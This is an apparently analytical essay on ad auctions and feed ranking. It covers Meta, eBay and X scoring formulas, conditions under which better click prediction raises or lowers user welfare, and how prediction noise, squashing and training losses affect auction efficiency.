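A platform can also decide what advertisers learn about users before they bid. In *Targeting and Privacy in Mobile Advertising* (2021), Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan used data from the largest in-app ad network in an Asian country to train a model that predicts clicks. They combined it with an auction model to estimate the effects of letting advertisers target more or less precisely. Showing each user the ad they were most likely to click would have raised the average click-through rate by 66.8% over the network's existing system.

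By one estimate, total surplus grows as targeting becomes more precise, but the network's revenue does not always rise with it. Estimated revenue was highest when advertisers could not target people by their past behaviour. The network would therefore have a financial reason to give users some privacy, even though this would reduce efficiency. An increase in clicks does not by itself measure welfare, because it counts every click equally, whatever the click is worth to the advertiser or the user.

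*Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (Tunuguntla, Mela and Pratt) argues that this conflict comes from asking advertisers for a single bid. The paper's auction, which uses secret segments and separate bids, works like a menu of prices.

In the earlier example of one advertiser facing two segments, now with values between 0 and 100 cents, the platform offers three deals. The advertiser can pay 66 cents per showing to reach only users in the first segment, the same price to reach only users in the second, or 43 cents per showing to reach both. An advertiser with one high value and one low value chooses a single segment, and one with two moderate values takes both. Average revenue is 27.5 cents, compared with 25 cents if the platform reveals the segment and 27 cents if it hides the segment and offers only one price.

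With several advertisers, the platform ranks them by the extra revenue it would earn from serving each one, which it calculates from all of that advertiser's bids. The advertiser who values a segment most can therefore lose it. In one of the paper's examples, an advertiser who values the two segments at 70 and 20 cents loses the first to a rival who values them at 58 and 82 cents.

The table gives fuller results from their simulations of a retail platform. All changes are relative to a generalized second-price auction in which advertisers know the segment.

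| Auction | Revenue | Advertisers' gains | Auction welfare | Showings sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, segment revealed | – | – | – | 21% |
| Second-price, segment hidden | +14% | −28% | −4% | 40% |
| Best single-bid auction, segment hidden | +63% | +69% | +66% | 46% |
| Separate bids for each segment | +91% | +62% | +79% | 47% |

Hiding the segment without changing the auction benefits the platform at the expense of advertisers, but changing the auction as well benefits both. The rounded figures imply that for every 100 cents of welfare in the original auction, the platform collects about 59 cents and advertisers gain about 41. Making both changes raises these amounts to 112 and 67 cents.

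Much of this improvement comes from filling slots that the original auction leaves empty. The researchers gave that auction the reserve that earns the most revenue, and with that reserve it sells barely a fifth of its showings. Ranking by value with no reserve would sell many more, so the 79% is a gain over a revenue-seeking platform's standard auction, not over an efficient one. The reserve is also a minimum score, which Thompson and Leyton-Brown found earned less than a flat reserve per click. However, the researchers assumed that advertisers in the original auction would settle on the stable set of bids that earns the platform the most, which makes the estimated revenue gain more conservative.

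The new auction also requires advertisers to trust the platform a lot. An advertiser would submit 72 bids without knowing which one applied, and the platform would set prices using its own estimates of what similar advertisers are willing to pay. Google's advertisers couldn't tell when the company changed a much simpler rule.

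## Feeds that use platform weights instead of bids

Most of what people see in social media feeds has no bid attached. The platform chooses the weight on each predicted action, so the auction theorem does not apply directly. Paid listings on such sites still depend on what an advertiser or seller offers.

### Paid ranking on Meta and eBay

Meta sells ads on Facebook and Instagram by auction. Marketing firms that write guides for its advertisers describe the score in much the same way. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?* gives this version:

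total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click a link or buy something. The quality term draws partly on users' feedback on ads, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*.

Meta's formula multiplies the bid by the predicted chance of a purchase, then adds a quality term instead of multiplying by it, much as Google subtracts a cost for users' future attention. Suppose ad A bids $5 per purchase and ad B bids $4, each has a 1% chance of leading to a purchase, and their quality terms are 0.5 and 2 cents. B wins by 6 cents to 5.5. If a sharper predictor puts the chances for one user at 1.3% and 0.8%, A wins by 7 cents to 5.2. If the bids are truthful and the quality term measures what users gain in cents, the switch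 adds 1.8 cents to the combined welfare of users, advertisers and Meta, but the user's own gain falls from 2 cents to 0.5. Sharper predictions spread out the products of bid and probability but don't change the quality terms, so quality probably decides fewer auctions.

Jon Loomer's *How to win the Meta ad auction* explains that Meta usually sets bids automatically to get as many of the advertiser's chosen actions as the budget allows. Badanidiyuru's counterexamples, in which bidders have budgets, may therefore describe Meta's auction better than a theorem that assumes truthful bidding.

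Marketplaces also rank their paid listings by expected revenue. Kocher and Arun, in *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings*, describe how eBay does this. Some sellers pay for each click, and their expected revenue per showing is the chance of a click times the bid. Others pay a percentage of the price, called the ad rate, only if the item sells:

expected revenue = chance of a sale × price × ad rate

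A $40 item with a 2% chance of selling and an ad rate of 5% scores 4 cents. An auction item needs a different calculation, because the bids it already has will bring in revenue whether or not eBay shows it again. If bidding has reached $30, eBay can expect $1.50 at the same ad rate. If showing the item again has a 2% chance of attracting a bid, and that bid would raise the price by an average of $4, the extra showing is worth 0.4 cents. Kocher and Arun treat expected revenue as one term in a larger score that also covers relevance and engagement.

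### Unpaid ranking on X

X publishes much of the code for its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with recommendations from elsewhere. A model called Phoenix reads the user's past activity and predicts how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions. The May 2026 version lists 15, including liking, replying, sharing, lingering on a post, and reporting it. X gives this formula for the score:

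score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Reports, blocks and similar actions have negative weights. Later steps lower the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

The May version gave the formula without the weights. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that on August 13, 2026, X added the weights it actually uses. At that time, copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as liking it.

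X has changed the weights several times since. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code from early December, lists weights of 0.708 for a like, 0.274 for a click, 20 for a copied link, −55.72 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. The table applies four of these weights to a post, using made-up probabilities.

| Action | Weight | Predicted probability | Contribution to score |
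|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 10% | +0.071 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | +0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | 0.1% | −0.056 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Total | | | +0.012 |

If the predicted chance of "not interested" were 0.2%, the total would drop to −0.044. Small errors in predicting rare actions can therefore change a post's rank substantially.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who already have. Some users misunderstood this in August, when a like counted 0.5, and concluded that one report cancelled out 468 likes. The paper adds that rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. That explanation of the weights is reasonable, but rarity alone wouldn't justify a large weight in a score meant to serve users. A rare action should have little effect on the score unless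 each occurrence reveals a large benefit or harm.

X handles ads separately. Its published code includes a module that places ads in the feed and is designed to keep them away from sensitive posts. PPC Land reported that Elon Musk promised in January to publish all the code that determines which posts users see, both "organic and advertising". But *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists the ads auction among the parts that X left out. Outsiders can therefore study how X scores unpaid posts but not how it chooses or prices ads.

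Facebook also has a separate system for ranking posts from the people, pages and groups a user follows. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* says that this system uses several models that work together and change frequently.

### What unpaid ranking lacks

In an ad auction, the information rent is the revenue the platform gives up to get advertisers to bid honestly. An unpaid feed has no information rent and no virtual value in the literal sense, because nobody reports a private value or pays for a place.

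Users sometimes tell the platform what they want. According to Meta's *Ranking and content*, tapping "Show more" on a Facebook post temporarily raises its score and those of similar posts, and "Show less" lowers the post's score. Users don't pay for the posts they ask for, and a false answer would only make their own feeds worse, so the platform doesn't need to use payments to get honest answers.

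Authors can't bid for a higher place, so they have more reason to game the system by writing posts that provoke replies or clicks, which raises the predicted probabilities. X now labels posts that push people to reply, and its code has a rule that excludes predicted replies to these posts from their ranking, although Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was already in force.

The two kinds of ranking still have the same structure:

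| | Ad auction | Unpaid feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the action | Relevance, p | Relevance, p |
| What the action is worth | Advertiser's value per click, v | Welfare value of the action, u |
| What the platform multiplies by | Virtual value | Platform's weight, m |
| Efficient ranking | p × v | p × u |
| Platform's ranking | p × virtual value | p × m |

The welfare value u depends on whose welfare we count and how we measure it. In the examples below, we count only users' welfare, and u is the most a user would pay, in cents, for what a click leads to.

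The weight m can reflect revenue even though no one pays for the post. Messing explains in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that engaging posts keep people on the site, where they see more ads and produce data used to target those ads. For simplicity, the examples treat m as the ad revenue in cents that a click eventually brings in. Real weights also reflect other goals. For instance, X's large penalties for reports probably protect users as well as future revenue.

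A search engine with truthful bids knows what clicks are worth and deliberately departs from the efficient order to earn more. A social media platform may not know u at all, so its ranking can be inefficient through ignorance as well as self-interest.

### The weight-to-value condition

When a platform ranks by p × m, refining its predictions never makes the ranking worse on average by the platform's own measure, for the same reason as in an auction. Badanidiyuru proves a similar guarantee for first-price auctions in which software bids towards a target cost per conversion with no budget limit. The software always bids the full target times the predicted probability, so the target behaves like a fixed weight.

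Whether users also gain depends on the weight-to-value ratio, m/u. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen don't consider feeds, so the following condition is an extension of their theorem and not a result from their paper. It applies to a score based on a single action, such as a click, with positive weights and welfare values:

*A flip-spread refinement can't lower welfare if m/u never falls as u rises.*

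When a click on one of two competing posts is worth more to the user, the platform's weight must favour that post by at least the same factor. For example, if the click is worth twice as much, the post's weight must be at least twice as high.

The proof follows the one for auctions, with m in place of the virtual value and u in place of the value per click. Suppose the new ranking puts post 1 above post 2 although post 2 is worth more per showing. Then p₁m₁ ≥ p₂m₂ and p₁u₁ < p₂u₂, which together give:

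m₁/m₂ ≥ p₂/p₁ > u₁/u₂

Post 1 therefore has the higher weight-to-value ratio, so under the condition, a click on post 1 must be worth at least as much as a click on post 2. This means u₁/u₂ is at least 1 and p₂/p₁ is above 1, so post 2 is more relevant. In a flip-spread refinement, post 2's old relevance advantage can't have been larger than its new one, so the old ranking also put post 1 first.

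So, as in the auction proof, swapping neighbouring posts until the old ranking becomes the new one never lowers welfare. This step assumes that position affects all posts by the same factor and that the worth of one post doesn't depend on the others. The second assumption is doubtful in a feed, where a fifth post about the same football match is probably worth less than the first. X's rule for repeated authors suggests its engineers see a similar problem.

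The auction theorem is a special case. There, u is the value and m is the value minus alpha times the information rent, so:

m/u = 1 − alpha × (information rent / value)

This ratio never falls as long as the rent never rises as a share of the value, the condition used in the original proof. Whether that condition holds depends on the shape of the distribution of advertisers' values in an auction, and on the weights the platform picks in a feed.

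A platform can satisfy the condition through the way it makes money, even if it ignores welfare. For example, a shopping site might take a 10% commission and rank unpaid listings by the chance of a sale times the commission. If buyers gain an average of 20% of the price on each purchase, meaning they would have paid that much more, the weight-to-value ratio is 0.5 for every item and the site's ranking is also the best for buyers. If the site instead charged a flat fee of $1 per sale, the ratio would be 0.5 for a $10 item and 0.05 for a $100 item. The condition would fail because the site would have no reason to favour the purchase that benefits the buyer more.

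A ranking can pass the test and still be inefficient. If clicks on two posts are worth 1 and 4 cents and the weights are 1 and 16, the ratio of weight to value rises from 1 to 4, so the ranking passes. With relevances of 0.9 and 0.2, the platform shows the second post, which is worth 0.8 cents per showing, instead of the first, which is worth 0.9. But a flip-spread refinement can't have caused this mistake, because the second post would also have won under the old predictions.

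### A refinement that lowers user welfare

Suppose a feed has room for one of two posts, a quiz and a recipe. A click on the quiz is worth 1 cent to the user and earns the platform 2 cents. A click on the recipe is worth 4 cents to the user and earns the platform 3 cents. The weight-to-value ratio falls from 2 to 0.75 as the click's value to the user rises, so the condition fails.

The old predictor gives both posts a relevance of 0.7. The new one gives the quiz 0.9 and the other post 0.5 for the half of users who are more likely to click the quiz, and reverses these values for the other half. Each post's relevance still averages 0.7, and because the old relevances were equal, the refinement is flip-spread.

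| | Quiz score | Recipe score | Post shown | Revenue per showing | User welfare per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, all users | 1.4 | 2.1 | Recipe | 2.10 cents | 2.80 cents |
| After, first half | 1.8 | 1.5 | Quiz | 1.80 cents | 0.90 cents |
| After, second half | 1.0 | 2.7 | Recipe | 2.70 cents | 3.60 cents |
| After, average | | | | 2.25 cents | 2.25 cents |

The refinement raises revenue by 7% and lowers user welfare by 20%. The first half of users would have gained 2 cents per showing from the recipe, even though they click it less often. The sum of platform revenue and user welfare falls from 4.9 to 4.5 cents.

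The loss occurs because the recipe's weight is only 1.5 times the quiz's, while a click on the recipe is worth 4 times as much to users. The platform switches to the quiz once the quiz is more than 1.5 times as relevant, but users benefit from the switch only if it is more than 4 times as relevant. When the quiz is between 1.5 and 4 times as relevant, better prediction leads the platform to show the quiz even though users would gain more from the recipe.

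Outside that range, the same weights do no harm. If the new relevances for the first half were 0.8 and 0.6, the platform would keep showing the recipe. If they were 0.9 and 0.2, the quiz would be the better choice for that half, so switching to it would raise welfare. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, since a refinement may be harmless or helpful even when the condition fails.

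It is hard to weaken, though, if the guarantee has to cover every flip-spread refinement. Whenever the more valuable of two posts has the lower weight-to-value ratio, some flip-spread refinement will lower welfare. If the more valuable post has the higher weight, as the recipe does, a refinement can lower welfare by making the other post more relevant for some users, by a factor between the ratio of the weights and the ratio of the values. If the more valuable post has the lower weight, it wins only when it is much more relevant, so a refinement that identifies users who are equally likely to click either post gives them the less valuable one.

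A platform could avoid the loss by giving some weight directly to user welfare. Suppose it multiplies relevance by a blend of u and m, with a share of alpha on m, like the mix of welfare and revenue in an auction. The quiz's weight becomes 1 + alpha and the recipe's becomes 4 − alpha. The recipe keeps its place with the first half of users as long as alpha is below about 0.79, so a little over a fifth of the weight on user welfare is enough here. A different refinement could still do harm, because the ratio of the blended weight to u falls as u rises for any alpha above zero. But it would do so only if it made the quiz more relevant by a factor in a narrower range.

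The condition also doesn't guarantee that users benefit when some clicks leave them worse off. If the quiz wastes people's time and a click on it leaves them 1 cent worse off, its weight-to-value ratio is −2, below the recipe's 0.75, so the ratio now rises with u, as the condition requires. Yet the same refinement cuts average user welfare from 2.8 to 1.35 cents, because half of users now get a quiz they would be better off without. Ads rarely raise this problem in the auction model, because an advertiser wouldn't bid for clicks it expected to lose money on.

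### Counting every click equally

The simplest feed maximises clicks by giving every click the same weight and ranking by relevance alone. Its weight-to-value ratio is 1/u, which is lower for more valuable clicks, so the feed fails the condition unless all clicks are equally valuable.

A feed that uses platform weights can still serve users better, on average, as its click predictions improve. If the worth of a click is unrelated to relevance, clicks on the posts the platform picks are worth as much as any others, so welfare rises in proportion to the number of clicks.

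For example, the quiz and the recipe tie when they have equal weights and equal relevances of 0.7. Suppose the platform then picks one at random. Users click 70% of the time and a click is worth 2.5 cents on average, so welfare is 1.75 cents per showing. After the refinement, each half of users gets the post they are more likely to click. The click rate rises to 90% and the average worth of a click stays at 2.5 cents, so welfare rises to 2.25 cents per showing. Clicks and welfare both increase by 29%.

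The comparison depends on the starting point. A click-maximising platform and the platform with weights of 2 and 3 both reach 2.25 cents after the refinement, but the click-maximising one started lower because it had been showing the quiz half the time. Its gain came from learning about tastes unrelated to which post was worth more.

The effect on user welfare depends on what the predictor learns as well as how much it learns. Suppose instead that the new information is whether a headline exaggerates. Exaggerated headlines are clicked 90% of the time, and each click is worth 1 cent to the user. Plain headlines are clicked 50% of the time, and each click is worth 4 cents. A predictor that can't distinguish them gives both a relevance of 0.7, so a platform with one of each chooses at random and produces an average of 1.45 cents of user welfare per showing. Once the predictor can distinguish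 them, the platform always picks the exaggerated headline. The click rate rises from 70% to 90%, and user welfare falls to 0.9 cents per showing.

Both refinements improve the click rate by the same amount, so a platform that tracked only clicks couldn't tell the helpful one from the harmful one.

### Scores that add several actions

X's score adds up many actions, and so does the welfare it produces. If each action k has a weight m and a welfare value u of its own, then:

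score = m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + …

welfare = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + …

A post no longer has a single weight-to-value ratio, because the ratio of its score to its welfare depends on the mix of actions users are likely to take. A better predictor changes that mix. Checking each action separately isn't enough, as the next example shows.

Suppose a feed counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and shares, with a weight of 4. A like comes with 1 cent of benefit to the user, and a share with 2 cents. The ratio of weight to benefit is 1 for likes and 2 for shares, so it rises with the value of the action and the weights look safe. The table shows predicted actions for two posts, before and after a refinement that splits users into two equal groups.

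| Per 100 showings | Likes | Shares | Score | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, post A | 40 | 12 | 88 | 64 cents |
| Before, post B | 44 | 12 | 92 | 68 cents |
| First group, post A | 40 | 20 | 120 | 80 cents |
| First group, post B | 80 | 8 | 112 | 96 cents |
| Second group, post A | 40 | 4 | 56 | 48 cents |
| Second group, post B | 8 | 16 | 72 | 40 cents |

The refinement is flip-spread for likes and for shares. Before it, the platform shows everyone post B. Afterwards, it shows post A to the first group and still shows post B to the second. The first group shares post A more, but would like post B twice as often and benefit more from it. The average score rises from 92 to 96, while user welfare falls from 68 to 60 cents.

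Before the refinement, both posts had a score-to-welfare ratio of about 1.4. After it, the ratio for the first group is 1.5 for post A and 1.2 for post B, because the new predictor attributes A's appeal in that group to shares, which the platform overweights.

Every refinement helps users on average if the weights are proportional to the welfare values, because the score is then welfare in different units. If they are only roughly proportional, there is a weaker guarantee, provided all the weights and values are positive. For example, if the highest weight-to-value ratio among the actions is twice the lowest, the top-scoring post delivers at least half the welfare of the best post available, because the same score can represent at most twice as much welfare in one post as in another. In the table, post A gives the first group 83% of the welfare that post B would. This guarantee limits how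 bad the ranking can be, but doesn't rule out a refinement that makes it worse.

X's weights would be proportional to users' benefit only if a copied link reflected about 28 times as much benefit as a like and 73 times as much as a click. That could be true, since people may copy links only to posts they find unusually good, but they also share posts that outrage them. A bookmark has a weight of zero, although someone who saves a post presumably wants to read it again. A user who enjoys a post without doing anything that X predicts adds nothing to its score.

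### What a platform would have to measure

A platform knows its own weights and its models' predictions. To apply the test, it would also need the welfare value of each action, in a unit comparable across posts. The size of the unit doesn't matter, because doubling every u halves all the ratios and leaves their order unchanged.

The zero point does matter. Suppose the platform estimates u from a survey, and the quiz scores 1 and the recipe 4. With weights of 2 and 3, the ratios of weight to score are 2 and 0.75, so the condition fails. If the survey used a scale that added 10 to each score, the ratios would be 0.18 and 0.21, and the condition would appear to hold. A score of zero therefore has to mean that the user is no better or worse off for having clicked. Ordinary ratings from one to five don't have this property.

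The value of a click also differs between users. Suppose one user gains 1 cent from a click on the quiz and 4 cents from a click on the recipe, while another gains 4 cents from the quiz and 1 cent from the recipe. The first user needs the recipe's weight to be at least four times the quiz's, and the second needs the reverse. No fixed pair of weights satisfies both, so a platform with varied users would have to personalise its weights as well as its predictions.

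It would then have to compare the old and new predictions for every pair of competing posts to see whether the refinement is flip-spread. Each time X builds a feed, it looks up its labels for the top 200 posts it might show the user, according to Mick. If all of these compete, they form 19,900 pairs. A new model would almost certainly bring the posts in some pairs closer together without reversing their order, as a new click model does for ads.

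To evaluate a particular launch, a platform could more simply run the old and new models on the same requests, find the posts that change places, and measure what those posts are worth to users. Posts that keep their places don't affect the change in welfare. This comparison would show whether the launch improves welfare, but it wouldn't prove that the next refinement will be safe. It works for scores that combine any number of actions.

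The results would also go out of date when the platform changed its weights. Between August and December, X raised its penalty for "not interested" by 29%, from 43.2 to 55.72, but it raised the weight of a like by 42%, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. Only these relative weights affect the order of posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that platforms tend to adjust such weights often.

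Outside researchers can do much less, because they can read X's weights but don't have the trained parameters of the model that makes the live feed's predictions. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann calls the newer code less transparent than it first appears. Older versions contained explicit measurements that outsiders could criticise, such as comparisons of Republican and Democratic posts, whereas the current one leaves the selection to a trained model. Researchers can't check whether an update was flip-spread without that model's predictions, or check the weights without data on what users gain.

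## Errors in learned click predictors

Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen's theorem assumes that every prediction, before and after a refinement, equals the true click frequency of its category. A trained model only estimates these frequencies from past clicks. Its estimates can fit the clicks better overall and still cause the wrong ads to rank first.

### Noise

Suppose two ads both have a true relevance of 0.5, and the model predicts either 0.6 or 0.4 for each, independently and with equal chance. The advertisers value a click at 1.0 and 0.8 and bid truthfully. The first ad should win, because it is worth 0.50 per showing and the second is worth only 0.40. But when the model predicts 0.4 for the first ad and 0.6 for the second, their scores are 0.40 and 0.48, so the second ad wins. This happens a quarter of the time and reduces welfare by 0.10 each time, so the noise lowers average auction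 welfare by 0.025, or 5%.

Errors of this size are plausible. In *Loss Functions for Predicted Click-Through Rates in Auctions for Online Advertising*, Hummel and McAfee (2017) estimate that the average error in predicted clicks for new ads is likely 20% to 30%.

Noise also changes what advertisers pay. When the predictor overestimates the winner's relevance, the winner pays less per click, because a lower bid would still have won. In this example, revenue falls from 0.40 to 0.35 per showing, and the advertisers' share rises from 0.10 to 0.125.

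The noise gives advertisers no reason to bid untruthfully in this single-slot auction, but in other designs prediction errors can also distort bids. *Truthful by Omission* (2026), which proposes an auction for ads in language-model products, gives an example in which an advertiser who values a click at 1.5 gains 7% by claiming to value it at 3. The paper proves that such gains, and the accompanying loss of welfare, stay small if every prediction is close to the truth.

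### A lower loss without a refinement

A new model can have a lower logistic loss than the old one and still reduce welfare. Suppose the old predictor gives both ads a relevance of 0.5 for everyone. In fact, half of users click each ad 80% of the time, and the rest click each ad 20% of the time. The new model distinguishes the two groups, but with some noise. For each ad, it predicts 0.9 or 0.7 for the first group and 0.3 or 0.1 for the second.

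| | Old predictor | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average logistic loss | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Auctions won by the wrong ad | 0% | 25% |
| Auction welfare per showing | 0.500 | 0.475 |

Knowing how readily a user clicks improves the predictions for both ads equally, so it greatly reduces the loss without affecting the ranking. The noise affects the ranking because it differs between the ads.

The new predictions still average 0.5, as a refinement requires, but they aren't the true rates of the categories they define. Frequent clickers click 80% of the time whether the model predicts 0.9 or 0.7. If the model had predicted 0.8 and 0.2, welfare would have stayed at 0.500. So a platform that ranks by value can't infer that a new model will raise welfare just because its loss is lower, even though a true refinement would never lower welfare on average.

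### Maximisation bias

In the original example, the predictions for each ad average 0.5, so the model is unbiased for each ad. But the winning ad's prediction is 0.6 three times in four, so it averages 0.55. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) uses almost the same example to explain maximisation bias. A platform that selects ads with high predictions tends to select ads whose predictions are too high. With ten such ads instead of two, at least one prediction of 0.6 is almost certain, so the winner's prediction averages nearly 0.6.

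Fan and his co-authors study companies that buy ad space for many advertisers. Each company picks the most promising ad from its pool and bids according to the predicted click rate, so an overestimate makes it bid too much. In a search auction, the effect depends on how the errors vary from ad to ad. If every score were 5% too high, the order of the ads would be unchanged, although more ads would pass a minimum score.

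Usually some predictions are noisier than others, and choosing the post with the highest prediction favours the noisy ones. For example, suppose a feed correctly predicts that users will click a familiar post 50% of the time, and compares it with a new post whose true click rate is 45%. If the prediction for the new post is equally likely to be 55% or 35%, the feed chooses the worse post half the time.

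The correction that Fan and colleagues propose starts by training the model twice on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The disagreement between the two copies gives an estimate of the noise. The company then compares this noise with the variation in predictions across all the ads it might show:

λ = 1 − (variance due to noise) / (variance of predictions across ads)

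It makes the adjustment in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click:

corrected log-odds = λ × predicted log-odds + (1 − λ) × average log-odds

If noise accounts for a tenth of the variance, λ is 0.9. With average log-odds of −3 (a click rate of 4.7%), the correction would then lower a prediction of 20% to 17.5%. The correction doubles the cost of training, but the company needs only one copy of the model to serve ads. It never changes the order of the click predictions, though it can change the order of the ads once the platform multiplies the predictions by different bids.

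Fan and colleagues tested this on 15 million records from the advertising company Criteo, using a recommendation model published by Meta. They removed many of the most likely clicks from the test data to imitate a pool of ads that a company has mostly never shown. Among the 2% of ads with the highest predictions, the average prediction was 3.23% above the actual click rate before the correction and 0.44% below it afterward. For the top 10%, it was 3.94% above before the correction and 0.47% below afterward.

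Standard recalibration methods, which compare predictions with observed clicks, left overestimates of 1.6% to 2.3%. Adding the new correction reduced these to between 0.9% and 1.6%. On its own, the new correction had the smallest average error, but its results varied more from run to run. The tests are good evidence that the correction makes the selected ads' predicted click probabilities more accurate, but they involved no bids, so they don't measure its effect on auction welfare.

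### When shrinking the estimates raises efficiency

Lahaie and McAfee showed that squashing, which means raising measured click rates to a power below 1, can make an auction more efficient when click rates are uncertain. Their condition uses the best estimate of an ad's true click rate, given its measured rate and what is typical of other ads. If the ratio of this estimate to the measured rate falls as the measured rate rises, squashing with some power slightly below 1 increases expected welfare.

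Suppose a platform expects a new ad to have a click rate of 5% and gives this expectation as much weight as data from 100 showings. After 100 actual showings, its best estimate is halfway between 5% and the measured rate.

| Measured click rate | Best estimate | Best estimate divided by measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5% | 1.75 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 0.75 |

If one ad has a measured click rate of 10% and a bid of 100 cents, and a second has a measured click rate of 5% and a bid of 160 cents, their scores are 10 and 8 cents. Using the best estimates of their click rates, the ads are worth 7.5 and 8 cents, so the platform should show the second ad. Squashing with a power of 0.5 corrects the ranking because it reduces the first ad's advantage in click rate from a factor of 2 to 1.41, which is less than the second ad's advantage in bids, a factor of 1.6.

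Lahaie and McAfee prove that the condition holds for many common distributions. For most of them, no single power gives exactly the right order. The lognormal is an exception, and its best power is:

power = (variance of true differences) / (variance of true differences + variance of noise)

Both variances are of the logarithms of click rates, and the formula assumes that the platform has the same number of observations of each ad. The power is 0 when there is no data, so the platform ranks by bid alone, and it approaches 1 as data accumulates. In the example with two ads with a relevance of 0.5, all the variation in predictions is noise, so ranking by bid alone recovers the whole 0.025.

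Lahaie and McAfee analysed Yahoo's search logs from June 2010 to see how much squashing real auctions might need. They sampled 200 keywords, 20 from each tenth of the range of search volumes. The best squashing power averaged 0.64 for keywords with fewer than 180 clicks a month and 0.78 for those with more.

These powers apply to click rates measured separately for each ad. A modern model also learns from similar ads and queries, and its training usually discourages extreme estimates, so it may need much less squashing. Lahaie and McAfee didn't estimate the right power for machine-learned predictions, and the Yahoo results are better evidence about 2010 auctions than about current ones.

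Squashing can therefore improve efficiency or raise revenue. In the two-ad example, a power of 0.5 raises welfare from 0.475 back to 0.50 and revenue from 0.35 to 0.40. If the predictions were exact, the same power could still raise prices, but any change to the order would lower welfare. An outsider who saw only the power and the rise in revenue couldn't tell whether welfare had also risen.

A platform that squashed only to correct for noise in its click predictions would squash less on busy keywords, and less as those predictions improved. If it squashed for revenue, it would have a reason to continue even with perfect predictions. In internal records, Google described its squashing as a way to raise prices, which suggests that noise wasn't the main reason.

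### Training a predictor for the auction

Logistic loss penalises an error according to its size, whether or not it changes which ad wins. Hummel and McAfee derive a loss that measures the welfare an error costs. Let b be an advertiser's bid, p the true click rate of its ad and q the predicted rate. Let A be the highest rival score, with density g. The error changes the winner only if A lies between bp and bq, and it then costs the difference between bp and A:

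economic loss = ∫ |bp − A| g(A) dA, over all A between bp and bq

Suppose the bid is 100 cents, the true rate is 2%, and the highest rival score is uniform between 1 and 3 cents. If the model predicts 3%, the ad wins every auction, including the half it should lose. Each of those mistakes costs half a cent on average, so the economic loss averages 0.25 cents per auction. A prediction of 6% causes the same loss because it doesn't change who wins, but logistic loss penalises this larger error almost ten times as heavily.

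Both losses are lowest on average when the prediction equals the true click rate. Given enough data, a model that could represent every true rate would therefore make the same predictions under either loss. The choice of loss matters when the model lacks relevant information and training must accept larger errors in some cases to reduce them in others. The economic loss gives more weight to accuracy where competing scores are likely to be close.

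In Hummel and McAfee's simulations, average welfare rose very little. When the models lacked some relevant features, it rose by 0.006% to 0.07%, depending on how many were missing. The gain never exceeded 0.14%, even in simulations where the average prediction error was more than 100%.

By a rough calculation, improving every prediction by 10% would change the winner in about 10% of auctions and add about 5% to welfare in each of those, for a total gain of about 0.5%. Changing the loss function should add much less, because it makes some predictions better and others worse.

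They also ran a live test on AdSense, Google's service for placing ads on other websites. Welfare rose by 0.03%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56% to 0.61%. Detecting a gain as small as those in the simulations would have taken more than 400 times as much traffic. The test makes a gain of several percent very unlikely for that system, but doesn't establish that there was any gain.

When a predictor is trained for revenue, the prediction that minimizes its loss may also be wrong. Hummel and McAfee show that such a model should underestimate the click rates of high bidders, who will probably win anyway and will pay more per click if their rates are underestimated. It should overestimate the click rates of low bidders, who rarely win but often set the winner's price. A platform could use such a model to get much the same effect as squashing without visibly changing its ranking formula.

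The economic loss requires an estimate of how rival scores vary. Lyu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Ranking Losses of Click-Through Rates Prediction for Welfare Maximization*, avoid this estimate by comparing ads in pairs. When the model ranks one ad above another, the pairwise loss depends on the difference between their observed values. An ad's observed value is its bid if the user clicked and zero otherwise.

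The loss has to use the size of this difference. Suppose ad A has a bid of 1,000 cents and a click rate of 1%, while ad B has a bid of 10 cents and a click rate of 90%. Ad A is worth 10 cents per showing and ad B is worth 9. But in 89% of comparisons the user clicks B and not A, so a loss based only on which ad did better would train the model to rank B first. Lyu and colleagues' method counts each of A's rare clicks as 1,000 cents, which gives the right order on average.

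A ranking loss on its own doesn't produce correct probabilities, so Lyu and colleagues add logistic loss to it. On data from Criteo, the combined loss raised welfare by 1.2%, from 1.4448 to 1.4622. A version that replaced the observed clicks with another model's predictions, which are less noisy, raised it by 1.5%. This version was slightly worse than the original model at giving clicked ads higher predictions than unclicked ones, so the most efficient model wasn't the best at predicting clicks.

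These gains are many times larger than those Hummel and McAfee found. One possible reason is that Hummel and McAfee's simulations assumed unlimited training data, whereas Lyu and colleagues trained on a finite sample, where a different loss may also reduce noise. The Criteo data also had no bids and didn't record which ads had competed with each other, so Lyu and colleagues generated artificial bids and treated arbitrary batches of ads as auctions. Their results show that the method can work, but the gains might be much smaller in a live auction.

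### Calibration after selection

A platform can try to correct its predictions by comparing them with the clicks on the ads it shows, but changing the predictions also changes which ads it shows. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) demonstrates this with two ads that have bids of 4 and 2 and true click rates of 70% and 10%. The model can't distinguish the ads, so it gives both the same prediction. The platform shows every ad whose bid times prediction is at least 1.

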